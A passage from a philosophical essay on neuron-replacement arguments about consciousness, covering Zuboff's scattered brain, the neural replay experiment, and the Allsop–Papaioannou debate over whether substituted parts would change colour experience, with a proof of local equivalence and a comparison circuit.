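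William Hasker's argument is closer to the traditional one. He holds that a person's awareness of a whole scene cannot consist of different parts of the person being aware of different parts of the scene. According to Closer To Truth, a website about philosophy and science, he concludes that a collection of physical parts cannot have unified experience, so the brain must generate a single "field of consciousness" that does. The field is distinct from the brain and acts back on it. *Against Emergent Dualism* (Rickabaugh, 2018) classes this as substance dualism, the view that minds and bodies are different kinds of thing. But unlike Clarke's soul, Hasker's field arises naturally once a brain is complex enough, and *Creation, bugs, and emergence* (Hasker, 2021) connects it with biological evolution.

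*Emergent Dualism and Personal Origin* explains the view by analogy with a field of force. The analogy is helpful, but it also shows that little follows about simplicity. A magnetic field is one field although it is stronger in some places than in others, and whatever sees a red strawberry on a green leaf must likewise have some variety within it. Hasker can accept this because he needs to claim only that the subject works as a whole and not as a system of separate parts. His opponents will say that a brain is a system of parts that works as a whole. The staircase circuit shows that this is possible for comparison, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also possible for experience, so neither can assume an answer.

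*Combining Minds* defends the thesis that experiences can make up larger experiences in an intelligible way. It points out that physicalists also need some account of how the consciousness of a whole brain relates to that of its two hemispheres, if the hemispheres have any.

Even if Barnett or Hasker is right, Allsop gains little. In Barnett's examples, a person may well stay conscious while tiny men replace all of his neurons, because the person was never identical to the neurons. On such a view, a simple subject could keep seeing a uniformly red strawberry as long as the substitutes affected it as the neurons had. Allsop would still need to show that the substitutes could not affect it in that way.

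### Zuboff's scattered brain

If a single connected system can compare, we need to know what connects its parts. In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), a work of philosophical fiction, Zuboff eliminates the possible answers one at a time. A young man is losing his body to a rot that spares his nervous system. His scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and stimulate it electrically so its neurons fire as they would during pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres.

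The friends first consider running a tiny wire across the gap for each broken connection. One of them, Cassander, worries that an experience of the whole may require the hemispheres to be next to each other. The others ask how the wires could affect the hemispheres, since no neuron would fire any differently. They drop the plan anyway, because the signals would take slightly longer to cross than before, which would garble the pattern of firing. Radio links would have the same fault.

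They then replace the link with an "impulse programmer" on each hemisphere, which plays a prepared sequence of the signals that would have come from the other half. There is no delay because nothing travels between the halves. This step also ends causal interaction between them. Previously, a neuron on the left could make a neuron on the right fire, but now the right half receives its signals whatever the left half does. Cassander objects again, and the others again ask what difference the change could make to any neuron.

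In the split toy comparator, detectors A and B are in the left half and C is in the right half. When both spots are red, C registers "same". If someone then turns B's spot green, a wire between the halves carries the change to C, which switches to "different". If a programmer replaces the wire, C keeps registering "same" because the prepared sequence makes it do so. The neurons fire identically in both arrangements as long as nothing unexpected happens, but only the wired system compares the spots.

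Having given up causal connection, the friends see no reason to run the two halves at the same time. They keep dividing the brain, and ten centuries later each neuron has its own bath and attendant. By then people again assume that the order of firing matters, though nobody can say why. An attendant named Spoilar notices that one neuron could stand in for every other neuron of its type. If timing doesn't matter either, a single firing of each type would be enough for every possible experience, and such firings happen all the time in the attendants' own heads. The theory then implies that every experience is already occurring. It also destroys its own evidence, because a scientist's experience of studying brains could occur even if no such brains existed. Spoilar concludes that the theory is absurd unless Cassander was at least partly right.

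Zuboff does not say which of Cassander's conditions to keep. Nearness is a weak choice because it is hard to see why a few extra centimetres between neurons should matter if the signals arrive on time. Causal connection is a better choice. Keeping it would allow the wires but rule out the programmer, so Spoilar's conclusion would not follow.

Delay is not a fundamental obstacle to wires or radio either. Barnett's retelling of the story points out that radio signals are far faster than signals between neurons. A radio signal covers 10 kilometres in about 33 microseconds, while a fast nerve fibre takes about a millisecond to carry a signal 10 centimetres. The designers could therefore hide the delay over short distances, but not between opposite sides of the Earth, where it would be nearly 70 milliseconds.

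This matters to the replacement arguments because the scientists' question, how any neuron could tell the difference, sounds much like Papaioannou's reasoning about a new part and its neighbours. But a locally equivalent chip responds to whatever inputs arrive, whereas a programmer sends out the same sequence regardless. Chalmers's chips are therefore like the wires, so one can reject the programmed brain as absurd and still accept every system in his series.

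### Replaying a brain's activity

*Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) turns Zuboff's story into an imaginary laboratory experiment. Researchers record every action potential, the electrical pulse with which a neuron fires, in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then play the recording back into the same neurons using a voltage clamp, a device that holds a neuron's voltage at a value the experimenter chooses and overrides all other influences on it. Every neuron fires exactly as before, and she presses the button again. The question is whether she also sees green this time.

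The neurons stop interacting causally at this first step, while the brain is still whole and its connections are intact. Later steps block the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and then cut out the visual cortex and move it away. Neither step affects the timing of any neuron's firing, because the clamps already control it. Gidon and colleagues ask why anyone who thinks the woman sees green during the first replay should change their mind at a later step. If nobody should, then neurons scattered across the world could together see green.

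They contrast the replay with Pylyshyn's replacement of neurons by chips, which changed the material but kept the causal relations between the parts. The replay removes the causal relations and keeps the material, at least at first. The two cases therefore separate the material from the causal relations, which always go together in a normal brain. Someone who thinks that experience depends on organisation, in Chalmers's sense, should say that it survives the replacement by chips, but has no reason to say that it survives the replay. Someone who thinks it depends on neurons firing in a certain pattern may say the reverse.

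Gidon and colleagues find that many of the scientific theories of consciousness they review give no clear reason to deny that the woman sees green at any stage. One of these is the global workspace theory, which identifies consciousness with making information widely available across the brain. They include it because a replay could reproduce the same pattern of activity, but reproducing the pattern does not seem to be enough. If making information available means that other processes can respond to it, then nothing is available during the replay, since no neuron responds to any other. Theories that identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field imply that it could survive until surgery changes the field, while integrated information theory implies that it ends with the first replay.

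They also compare the brain to a heart. If researchers replayed the activity of every heart muscle cell, the heart would pump blood even though its cells no longer affected one another. Why should consciousness be different? The comparison is useful because some of what a brain does is clearly different from pumping. A heart pumps if blood moves through it, whatever makes its cells contract, but a comparator compares only if its response depends on the items. A replayed comparator therefore does not compare, even when its answer is correct. The analogy does not show whether having an experience is more like pumping or comparing.

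A later version makes the choice harder. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a small network of five neurons with two inputs. Green light turned on both inputs and made all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turned on only one input and made one neuron fire. The simulated clamp measured each neuron's voltage and injected current only if the voltage differed from the recording made under green light. During playback under red light, the clamp supplied the missing input. During playback under green light, it injected no current, and the neurons affected one another just as they would have without the clamp.

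But with the clamp in place, the network would have produced its response to green whatever the input, even a red light. Gidon and colleagues conclude that the clamp changes the computation, because a computation includes what the network would do with other inputs. If experience depends on computation, the clamp should therefore be able to alter or abolish an experience without doing anything to the brain. They regard this as a paradox for the view that experience depends on computation.

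One response is that experience depends on the causes actually at work, not on what would have happened otherwise. This seems right about comparison. Imagine a woman who compares two strawberries and says that they match, while a prompter stands ready to make her say "same" if she is about to say anything else. He stays silent, and her answer comes from looking at the strawberries, so she did compare them, even though she could not have given any other answer.

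If the same is true of experience, then local equivalence is a stronger condition than experience requires, because it also covers inputs that never occur. This does not weaken the case for substitution, because a locally equivalent part preserves both the signals that its neighbours actually receive and those they would have received given other inputs. A brain with such parts therefore differs from both the replayed brain and the brain under an idle clamp.

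## The objection: a comparison system would detect the replaced part

Brent Allsop thinks nobody could make locally equivalent replacements, at least for the parts of the brain responsible for colour experience. People compare colours by their felt qualities, he argues, so they would notice if a replacement supplied a different quality. If he is right, it does not help Chalmers that a brain made of locally equivalent parts would still compare things.

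The objection comes from a forum debate and a short paper, not from a large academic literature. Allsop has argued for it on mailing lists for more than 25 years, mostly against the same few opponents. The short paper, *Physicists Don't Understand Color* (Allsop, 2023), is nine pages long. A longer one, *Representational Qualia Theory* (Allsop, 2010), sets out the theory behind it, and he finished that in 2001. The mailing-list messages cover substitution in more detail than either paper, but he wrote them quickly, and they are not always consistent.

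The objection has also changed over time. *Replacing neurons with chips* (Broderick, 1997) quotes a 1997 message in which Allsop wrote that a person would notice the first replaced part of her visual cortex as a blind spot. In later versions, she notices a mismatch between the new part and its neighbours. Broderick replied that the brain replaces its atoms and molecules all the time, and asked at what point a replacement would make a difference. Allsop can answer that the brain replaces glutamate with more glutamate, which doesn't test what would happen if something else took its place.

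### A world with three colours

Allsop describes a simplified world in which the only colours are red, green and white. In this world, the neurotransmitter glutamate has the quality of redness, glycine has greenness and aspartate has whiteness. A single neuron binds these qualities together, so a person looking at a strawberry among leaves is aware of the redness and the greenness at once.

In the exchange with Papaioannou, Allsop describes a model of comparison with three elements. One supplies redness, another supplies greenness, and the third binds the two into a single experience and signals whether they are alike. In *Theoretical Breakthrough?* (Allsop, 2017), he adds that the binding neuron fires only when at least two things differ in quality.

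Allsop uses the chemicals as placeholders and does not claim that glutamate really is redness. *Why stop at glutamate?* (Allsop, 2023) calls that idea "probably an overly simplistic hypothesis", since there are so many shades of red. He chose it because it would be easy to refute. If someone experienced redness with no glutamate present, researchers could rule glutamate out and try something else. He thinks redness might belong to a protein or some other molecule, but he says it could not belong to anything as large as a whole module of the brain, because a person's visual experience has thousands of spots that can each change colour separately. The fact that real brains use glutamate for many things besides colour therefore does not answer his objection.

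Allsop sometimes lets his placeholder, "glutamate", stand for a pattern of activity. In *Quantum consciousness, quantum mysticism, and transhumanist engineering*, Papaioannou (2017) answers a message in which Allsop says to read "glutamate" as a set of neurons firing in a particular way. A silicon chip does not have redness if redness is a chemical, but if redness is a pattern of firing, chips that reproduced the pattern might have it too, and Allsop would have no reason to disagree with Chalmers. The objection works only if a substitute would fail to reproduce redness.

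### The argument

Allsop does not set out his argument as a list of premises, but it can be put like this:

1. A person's knowledge of colour is made of felt qualities, such as redness, which belong to something in her brain.
2. The comparator responds to these qualities themselves.
3. A substitute made of something else lacks the quality of the original part.
4. So when a substitute replaces one part, the comparator must report a difference.
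5. So nobody can replace the parts one at a time while the person's behaviour stays the same.

Allsop supports the first premise by imagining a device between the retina and the optic nerve that turns the signal for red into the signal for green. A strawberry would then look green, although the fruit and the light had not changed. He concludes that the greenness belongs to the person's knowledge of the strawberry. The example shows that the quality depends on what happens after light reaches the eye, but not that it belongs to some particular material in the brain, and Chalmers could accept the whole example.

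Allsop is entitled to suppose his third premise, though it may seem to assume what he needs to prove, since he simply predicts that nothing else in the universe has the redness quality. Chalmers's arguments begin by supposing something similar in order to derive an absurd result, and Allsop is arguing that this result would not follow.

Most of the weight therefore falls on the second premise. Let *s* be the signal that a part sends and *q* its felt quality. There are two rules the comparator C might follow when it receives input from parts A and B:

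Signal rule: C registers "same" if s(A) = s(B), and "different" otherwise.

Quality rule: C registers "same" if q(A) = q(B), and "different" otherwise.

Suppose a surgeon replaces A with a unit that sends the same signals but has greenness instead of redness. The table shows what C would register under each rule.

| Spots in view | Qualities of A and B | Signal rule | Quality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
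| Red and green, before surgery | Redness, greenness | Different | Different |
| Red and green, after surgery | Greenness, greenness | Different | Same |
| Both red, before surgery | Redness, redness | Same | Same |
| Both red, after surgery | Greenness, redness | Same | Different |

Allsop objects to a case like the one in the second row. After Papaioannou's swap of transmitter and receptor, both of the binding neuron's inputs would use glycine, but the neuron would still signal that they differ. Allsop calls this a "trick". He says the operation has destroyed the person's ability to compare qualities, so it has not preserved everything the original system did.

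He is right that it would have destroyed this ability if the comparator had followed the quality rule. But the two rules give the same answers in a normal brain, where signals and qualities presumably change together. Allsop's evidence for the quality rule comes mainly from introspection. The 2010 paper points out that we can see red and green at the same time, and can tell that warmth is less like red than green is. These are observations about normal brains, so they fit the signal rule equally well. People notice when a red thing starts to look blue, but in every familiar case, such as putting on tinted glasses, the signals have changed too.

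Allsop suggests a stricter test with two copies of the three-element system. The surgeon replaces parts of one copy and leaves the other unchanged for reference, and a further comparator is bound to both. If both copies keep indicating "red" after one has lost its redness, the further comparator should reveal the difference. His 2023 paper describes a similar case in which a cable joins the brains of two people, as the corpus callosum joins the two hemispheres. If one person's redness is like the other's greenness, he says, both would experience this directly and could not be mistaken about it. But the cable and the further comparator would reveal the difference only if they responded to qualities and not just to signals, and whether they would is the point in dispute.

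Allsop's most specific suggestion is that a physical or chemical coupling between the two synapses might let the binding neuron respond to which transmitter and receptor each one used. This would be a physiological difference that biologists could look for, but he cites no evidence that such a coupling exists. Papaioannou's reply starts from the point that the coupling, if it existed, would be part of the interface that a substitute has to reproduce.

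### Replacing everything at once

Allsop accuses his opponents of making an "isolationist" mistake by considering one part at a time and forgetting how many others depend on it. A neuron that represents one spot on the strawberry, for example, may release glutamate at tens of thousands of synapses. If a surgeon replaced the glutamate with glycine at even one of them, Allsop says, the whole system would be "screaming" that the glycine was nothing like the redness around it.

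Allsop thinks a surgeon could avoid detection only by replacing everything to do with redness together: whatever has the redness, every detector of redness in the brain, the comparison system, and all the person's memories of redness. People also compare what they see now with what they saw before, so if the surgeon left the old memories in place, a strawberry might look different from every strawberry the person remembered. After a complete replacement, the person would have greenness wherever they once had redness, and no redness left to compare it with.

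A country can change which side of the road people drive on if everyone switches together, but not one car at a time. Similarly, Allsop can accept that a brain with its colours inverted would work perfectly well, while denying that any brain could work halfway through the change. If the halfway brains are impossible, Chalmers's argument against inverted qualia does not rule out complete inversion.

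The charge of isolationism is less convincing. Local equivalence already covers all of a part's effects on the rest of the system, whether it has one downstream synapse or ten thousand. Allsop also wants to consider whether the part's quality matches the qualities of other parts. But two things can match without affecting each other, as two bricks in different cities do, and the system can detect a mismatch only if the mismatch affects something.

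Allsop also describes a way for a substitute to succeed. In the 2017 exchange, he considers artificial units that represent redness with ones and greenness with zeros. He says a binding neuron not yet replaced will accept a one as redness only if something translates it back into the pattern of neurotransmitters the neuron normally receives. But the effectors on Chalmers's chips already perform this translation.

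So Allsop seems to have to accept that a chip with the right effectors would leave the comparator's output unchanged. He could still say that the redness belongs to the neurotransmitters and not to the chip. The person would then lose her redness only when the surgeon also replaced the binding neuron and removed the effectors between the chips. But by then the comparator would be a chip too, and on Allsop's account it would be comparing ones and zeros, so it could not report that the redness had gone.

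### Codes and qualities

Allsop thinks chips lack something because they represent things with codes rather than qualities. His 2023 paper compares three systems looking at a strawberry. One person represents it with redness, another with what the first would call greenness, and a robot with the word "red". The word isn't red, and nothing about it shows what it stands for, so the robot needs a dictionary. Similarly, a 1 in a computer might be a voltage or a hole in a piece of paper, and one needs to know the code to interpret it. Allsop says redness needs no dictionary because it is simply a fact about the person's knowledge.

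Engineers design computers so that a program runs the same way whatever represents its ones and zeros. If something else replaced the voltages and the machine still worked, the program could not report the change. But Allsop thinks a person whose redness changed to blueness would report it.

The contrast explains persuasively what words and numbers leave out. Someone who has never seen red will not learn what it is like from the word "red" or from the wavelength of the light. But a comparator can tell whether two signals match without a dictionary, just as a vending machine can reject a coin that differs from the standard without information about what coins are for. So a system can lack whatever Allsop's dictionary would supply and still make every comparison correctly.

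He also uses the dictionary to criticise brain research, arguing in *What is Consciousness?* (Allsop, 2023) that researchers who decode colours from brain activity would miss a person with inverted qualia. They train a separate decoder for each person using the colours she is shown, so it would learn to translate her unusual activity back into "red". This is a fair criticism of the method, but comparing the raw activity of two brains would not show whether their qualia differ either, unless one assumed that the same activity always has the same quality. Allsop accepts that his own method needs this assumption, which is why he calls it the "weak form" of communicating what an experience is like.

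A second contrast is how many things a system can take in at once. An ordinary processor has only a few registers, which hold the values it is working on, so it checks the pixels in a picture of a strawberry one after another, very quickly. Allsop says the brain binds all the spots into one experience, so that a person knows at once where each spot is and how it compares with every other. He has suggested that waves in the brain's electromagnetic field do this, an idea he associates with Steven Lehar's theory of perception.

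The number of comparisons needed depends on what the system has to find out. A picture with 1,000 spots contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, but a processor can establish that the whole strawberry is the same red by comparing one spot with each of the others, which takes only 999 comparisons. Engineers could build 999 circuits to make these comparisons at the same time. Such a machine would still use codes, so the difference between sequential and parallel processing is not the difference between codes and qualities.

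Allsop's claim may be about efficiency. In *Is Artificial Life Conscious?* (Papaioannou, 2022), which quotes him at length, he accepts that all three of his systems could in principle carry out the same computations and could all say that the strawberry is red. He argues that the two people need less hardware than the robot because they need no dictionaries. Even if he is right, a slower or bulkier comparator can give the same answers. A substitute that was too slow would fail the test of local equivalence because of its speed, not because it lacked redness.

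### Two readings of the objection

Allsop's statements support two different claims. The first, about behaviour, is that no substitute for the parts responsible for redness will work, because the person will always be able to report a difference. The second, about experience, is that a substitute might work perfectly and still leave out the redness.

Allsop makes the claim about behaviour in his 2022 message, where he predicts that substitution will fail. It also appears in his discussion of an operation that the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined in *Mind Children* (1988). A surgeon simulates part of a patient's brain on a computer and gives her a switch for moving between the simulation and the living tissue. The surgeon adjusts the simulation until she agrees that the two are nearly the same. Allsop predicts that software will not be enough to reproduce her experience, and says his theory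 is wrong if the same qualities can exist whatever hardware the software runs on.

This claim may require new physics. Jason Resch, another member of the list, replied to Allsop that all known physical laws are computable, so a computer could in principle predict when any neuron will fire. If no computer can do a neuron's job, he concluded, neurons must depend on unknown physical laws that no computer can simulate. That goes a little too far, because a substitute could predict what a neuron will do but fail, for ordinary engineering reasons, to produce its chemical outputs on time. Such a failure would not be evidence that the missing redness was to blame. In his message about glutamate, Allsop says that new physics is possible but that he doubts it.

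The claim about experience fits other passages better. The 2010 paper predicts that machines will one day pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to converse so well that people cannot tell it from a human. Allsop points out that machines in paint shops already identify colours more accurately than people do. But he thinks that a machine running only software would be lying if it claimed to know what salt tastes like. According to the paper's glossary, red and green could have similar causes and effects while differing in quality. If so, a comparator might be unable to tell them apart. His 2023 paper takes the opposite view, that something in the brain behaves as it does *because of* its redness.

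Ben Zaiboc, another participant in the debate, suggested that the disagreement arose because Allsop cares about what goes on inside the parts, while his opponents care only about how the parts interact. Allsop replied that this was close but incomplete, because a person's ability to *report* the difference mattered too. That reply commits him to the claim about behaviour, at least for a brain with some of its original parts.

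He can consistently make both claims if they are about different systems. A machine made entirely of chips might behave like a person without having any redness, while a brain half neurons and half chips would break down. But the comparator doesn't support the claim about experience. If a substitute works perfectly, the comparator's output is the same as before, and the person still says the strawberry is red all over. Anyone who thinks she has lost some of her redness must then explain how she could fail to notice, which is the difficulty Chalmers raised with Joe and the dancing qualia. The binding objection avoids that difficulty only if the claim about behaviour is true.

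## The reply: a detectable difference means the part was not equivalent

Stathis Papaioannou, one of Allsop's most persistent opponents on the mailing list, thinks the claim about behaviour is false of any part that does the original part's job. If a person could report a difference after the operation, the new part must have affected its neighbours differently, so it was not equivalent to the original. This reply requires only an account of how parts affect one another, not a theory of colour.

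### Parts and neighbours

Papaioannou gives the argument in five steps:

A. A brain is a system made of parts.

B. The parts interact with their neighbours.

C. If a new part interacts with its neighbours as the old one did, the whole system will behave as it did before.

D. If the old part was essential for qualia, the replacement would change the qualia but not the behaviour.

E. "Think about what it would mean if (D) were true."

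Steps A to C are only about behaviour. Step D introduces experience, and E is an invitation to find D absurd rather than an argument that it is. The reply to Allsop's claim about behaviour therefore depends entirely on C. John Clark, another member of the list, put the same idea to Allsop as a general principle that changes inside a part do not alter what the system does if they do not alter how the part interacts with other parts.

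To keep experience out of the discussion, Papaioannou imagines a "simple-minded engineer" who has never thought about consciousness and has to copy one part of the body. The engineer might use titanium rods for bones, or tiny electric motors for the proteins that help a neuron release its neurotransmitter. Papaioannou asks Allsop whether any component would be impossible to copy in principle, not just in practice, and what would make that component special.

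In a later message, Papaioannou describes a scientist looking for a substitute for glutamate. One neuron releases glutamate, which drifts across the gap to the next neuron, attaches to its receptors and makes it fire. The scientist may not know that these neurons help the person compare red with green. The first substitute, G1, attaches to the receptors but is a larger molecule and crosses the gap too slowly, so the neurons fire at the wrong times. G2 crosses at the right speed but attaches less well, which also upsets the timing. G3 crosses at the right speed and attaches just as glutamate does. With G3 in place of glutamate, all the neurons in the brain fire in the same sequence as before. Papaioannou says that if Allsop disagrees, he should name the specific thing glutamate did that G3 does not, without answering "redness" or "the binding system".

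Real glutamate does more than this. For example, cells clear it from the gap and reuse it, so a G3 that stayed in the gap too long would soon disturb the firing. The scientist would then need a G4. This makes the search harder, but each failure would still come from a physical difference the scientist could look for.

Allsop said the replacement argument assumes that neurons do only what the logic gates in a computer do. Rafal Smigrodzki denied this and gave an example that involves no computer. In his example, genetic engineers design a brain that uses D-glutamate, the mirror image of the usual L-glutamate molecule. They also redesign the receptors to fit it and add an enzyme that converts one form into the other. Papaioannou added that any "black box" would work equally well if it interacted with the rest of the brain as the original tissue did.

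The reply poses a dilemma for Allsop. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of the parts that send signals to the comparator. If the comparator's output changes, the new part must have sent something different, so it was not locally equivalent to the old one. If the comparator's output stays the same, so does everything that depends on it, including the nerve signals that control speech, and the person neither notices nor reports anything on the basis of the comparison. Papaioannou applies the same reasoning to the comparator itself, saying that its substitute must do whatever the original did, "otherwise the substituted component is not functionally identical".

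### A proof for any number of parts

Papaioannou does not prove step C, but it has a short proof that uses the same elements as Chalmers's definition of functional organisation. The proof covers both a chain of neurons and a system that takes in thousands of signals at once, though Allsop might suspect that this reasoning works only for the chain.

Divide a system into parts numbered 1 to n, and divide time into short steps. Let x_i(t) be the state of part i at step t. Let s_i(t) be everything that part i sends out at that step, including electrical signals, chemicals and any other influence. The person's body and surroundings can count as one of the parts, so the proof also covers what she says and how other people answer her. Each part follows two rules:

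s_i(t) = G_i(x_i(t))

x_i(t+1) = F_i(x_i(t), s_1(t), s_2(t), …, s_n(t))

Under the first rule, a part's output depends on its present state. Under the second, its next state depends on its present state and on the current outputs of all the parts.

We now replace part 1 with a substitute whose internal states and rules may be quite different. Local equivalence means that if the substitute receives the same inputs as the original up to any step, it sends the same output at the next step. Its first output, before it has received anything, must also be the same. We start the original and altered systems with parts 2 to n in the same states. We want to prove that at every step, all the signals and the states of parts 2 to n are the same in both systems.

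At step 0, parts 2 to n are in the same states in both systems, so they send the same signals. The substitute sends the same first signal as the original because it is locally equivalent.

Suppose the claim is true at every step up to t. Each of parts 2 to n is then in the same state at t in both systems and receives the same signals, so it is in the same state at t+1 and sends the same signal. The substitute has received the same inputs up to t as the original part, so it sends the same signal at t+1 as the original part does. The claim is therefore true at t+1.

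The claim is true at step 0, and if it is true up to any step, it is true at the next, so it is true at every step. The comparator is one of parts 2 to n, so it goes through exactly the same states as it would have without the operation, and so do the neurons that control speech.

It makes no difference whether the comparator receives its signals one after another or all together. The rule F_i can depend on all n signals at once, however complicated the dependence. If a comparator receives signals from ten thousand parts at the same instant and responds only to their overall pattern, it still receives the same pattern it would have received without the substitution.

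The surgeon can then replace part 2, because the altered system is also made of parts and the same proof applies to it. A block of parts can also count as one part, as it must when Chalmers connects neighbouring chips directly. If neurons behave partly at random, a locally equivalent replacement must give each output with the same probability as the original. Every sequence of events in the rest of the system is then as likely as before, as long as the parts' random variations are independent of one another.

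The conclusion follows almost entirely from the definition of local equivalence, so Allsop can hardly reject it. But the proof does not show that anyone could make a locally equivalent substitute for a neuron. It also assumes that s_i includes every influence a part has, even one that crosses no obvious interface. Allsop can still claim that every substitute would fail to reproduce some influence, but then he has to explain what that influence is.

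The proof also applies to Allsop's suggestion that a "neural ponytail", a cable between two brains, would reveal the missing redness. In *Mental Phenomena*, Papaioannou (2020) imagines a robot whose visual system contains an LM741, a common amplifier chip. An engineer replaces it with a TL071, which has different circuits but the same pin arrangement. The TL071 can respond faster, so the chips are not interchangeable in every device, but Papaioannou supposes that they perform identically in this robot. He says that even someone who connected the robot to their own brain with a neural ponytail would find no difference.

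That is correct if the cable carries only the signals that the chip sends to the rest of the robot, because the second brain is then just another set of parts. It might not be if the cable also measured currents inside the chip, since the two chips were never equivalent across that interface. Similarly, chemists could tell G3 from glutamate in a laboratory. As Papaioannou points out, they can detect glutamate and measure its concentration whether or not it has a redness quality. But a difference that a chemist's instruments detect may not affect anything in the brain.

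### Comparing eight spots

In the exchange with Papaioannou, Allsop says he does not see how anyone could build a comparison out of simpler parts, and asks for at least one description of how it might work. One such description follows.

Suppose a strawberry has a row of eight spots, each either red or green. A unit for each spot sends a signal if the spot is red and nothing if it is green. Seven more units compare neighbouring spots (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on to 7 with 8), and each sends a signal if its two spots match. Six AND gates combine the results. Each gate has two inputs and sends a signal only if it receives a signal on both.

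- Gate 1 combines comparisons 1–2 and 2–3.
- Gate 2 combines comparisons 3–4 and 4–5.
- Gate 3 combines comparisons 5–6 and 6–7.
- Gate 4 combines gates 1 and 2.
- Gate 5 combines gate 3 and comparison 7–8.
- Gate 6 combines gates 4 and 5. A signal from gate 6 means "all the same".

If the strawberry stays still while the signals pass through the circuit, the output is always right. When all eight spots match, every comparison and every gate sends a signal. Otherwise, the colour must change somewhere between spot 1 and spot 8, so at least one pair of neighbours differs. The comparison for that pair sends nothing, and neither does any gate that depends on it, including gate 6. Of the 2^8 = 256 possible patterns of red and green, the circuit outputs "all the same" for only two, all red and all green.

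No unit receives all eight inputs. Even gate 6 receives only two signals, one that depends on spots 1 to 5 and another that depends on spots 5 to 8. Each comparing unit can be built from parts that do no comparing. One part responds if both spots are red, another responds if neither is, and a third sends a signal if either of those responds.

This meets Allsop's challenge if comparing means correctly registering whether things match. He could reply, as with the staircase light, that conscious comparison is different. But if the circuit gives the right answer without being aware of the eight spots together, then correctly reporting that a strawberry is red all over does not require such awareness, even if people always have it when they make the report.

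### Replacing one spot, its receptors and the comparator

Suppose the circuit is part of a person's visual system, and that glutamate has redness and glycine has greenness, as in Allsop's simplified world. The unit for a red spot signals by releasing glutamate onto the units that compare that spot with its neighbours. The person is looking at a strawberry that is red all over, and she says the eight spots are all the same.

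First, a surgeon changes the unit for spot 4 so that it releases glycine instead of glutamate. Glycine does not bind to the glutamate receptors, so the comparing units respond as if spot 4 were green. Spot 4 no longer matches spots 3 and 5 in the comparisons, and the person says the spots are not all the same.

Both sides expect this report, but they explain it differently. Allsop says the system has detected greenness next to redness. Papaioannou says the signal has failed, and that replacing all the glutamate in a brain this way would probably kill the patient. The surgeon could test the two explanations by using G3 at spot 4 instead. If G3 has no more redness than glycine, but crosses the gap and binds as Papaioannou describes, the comparing units will receive their usual signal and the person will say the spots are all the same. That would mean the missing signal caused the first report,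 not the missing redness.

Next the surgeon leaves the glycine in place and fits matching receptors on the two comparing units that receive it. The person again says the spots are all the same. She is right about the strawberry and would be right about any other pattern, because the unit for spot 4 still releases nothing if the spot is green.

Finally, the surgeon replaces the whole comparator (seven comparing units and six gates) with chips. Converters turn the glutamate from seven of the spots and the glycine from the other into voltages. The person's answers stay the same.

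| Stage | What she reports | Her experience if redness belongs to glutamate | Her experience if it depends only on organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parts | All the same | Redness at all eight spots | Redness at all eight spots |
| Glycine at spot 4 | Not all the same | Greenness at spot 4 | Greenness at spot 4 |
| Glycine and matching receptors | All the same | Greenness at spot 4 | Redness at all eight spots |
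| Chips as the comparator | All the same | Greenness at spot 4, though perhaps no longer in one experience with the rest | Redness at all eight spots |

Allsop has sometimes accepted that the behaviour would stay the same at the last stage. In a message that Papaioannou answered in January 2017, Allsop imagined replacing a simple comparator with silicon and translators, and agreed that the result would function identically. Two weeks later, in their exchange, he wrote that his simple system "behaves exactly as we both predict".

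He makes an exception for a brain with many more colours and spots, where he thinks everything has to change at once. But if a translator works for one input, a surgeon can fit one to each of a thousand inputs, one after another. The proof applies after each operation, however many inputs there are.

### Has the surgeon removed the comparison of qualities?

The third row of the table is what Allsop calls a "trick", because the person says that all the spots match, although Allsop supposes that one has greenness and the others have redness. Allsop replies that the surgeon has removed the comparison of qualities.

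A surgeon can remove a function only if the system had it, and the glycine case does not show whether it did. Because the surgeon also changed the receptors, Allsop can say that the receptors were the redness detectors and that the surgeon tampered with them. He makes a similar point about the simple-minded engineer by imagining a perfect glutamate detector that nothing else can trigger. It would never find glutamate in an imitation made of rods and wires, so the engineer would have to replace the detector too for the system to behave as it did before.

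That would be true of any brain that contained such a detector. But the engineer could then treat the glutamate and its detector together as one part, and the proof would apply to anything that gave the same outputs as the pair. Allsop accepts that such a replacement would leave behaviour unchanged. His point is that the new system would contain no glutamate, which nobody disputes.

G3 is a harder case for him because it leaves the original receptors in place. If he thinks the comparator would still detect the change, he has to say what physical effect redness has that Papaioannou's scientist missed.

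The difference might come from an ordinary effect, such as the coupling between synapses that Allsop suggested. The scientist could then correct her mistake by finding a molecule that also produced the coupling. The coupling would depend on properties such as the molecule's shape and charge, which a substitute could share without having redness.

Redness might instead have an effect that nothing else can produce. Glutamate would then influence neurons in ways that nobody could predict from its ordinary physical properties. In his reply to Allsop, Jason Resch describes a trade-off between simple qualia with new laws of physics, and simple physics with qualia that depend on complex organisation. He prefers the second, and compares it to biologists' shift from explaining growth and movement by a life force to explaining them by organisation.

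The comparison shows that something can seem basic and turn out to be complex, but we can observe organisms growing and moving. Part of the dispute is whether redness is like growth and movement in this respect. The first option would at least be testable, since neurons would sometimes fire when known chemistry predicted that they would not. But Allsop doubts that new physics is involved.

A third possibility is that redness is what glutamate is like in itself, while physicists describe only how glutamate behaves. This fits Allsop's claim that something in the brain behaves as it does because of its redness. He repeats the claim in an exchange with Resch, which Santostasi (2023) continues in *Symbol Grounding*. Resch had argued that physicists can tell us how things behave but never what they are, and took this to support functionalism. Allsop could accept this limit on physics and reply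 that it allows redness to be what glutamate is.

Even so, G3 would have a nature of its own that made it cross the gap and bind to the receptors in the same way. A brass key opens a lock partly because brass is hard, but a steel key of the same shape will also open it. Likewise, redness could have real effects in the brain and still be replaceable by something else with those effects. It would be irreplaceable only if its effects were unique, which leads back to the new physics that Allsop doubts.

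If redness has no physical effects, the comparator cannot respond to it. So Allsop has not identified any function of the original comparator that a locally equivalent substitute would lack. If redness belongs to glutamate, the person in the third row may well be unable to tell that one spot differs in quality from the rest. But the proof implies that her original comparator could not have detected the difference either if it had received the same signals from something without redness.

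### From the same reports to the same experience

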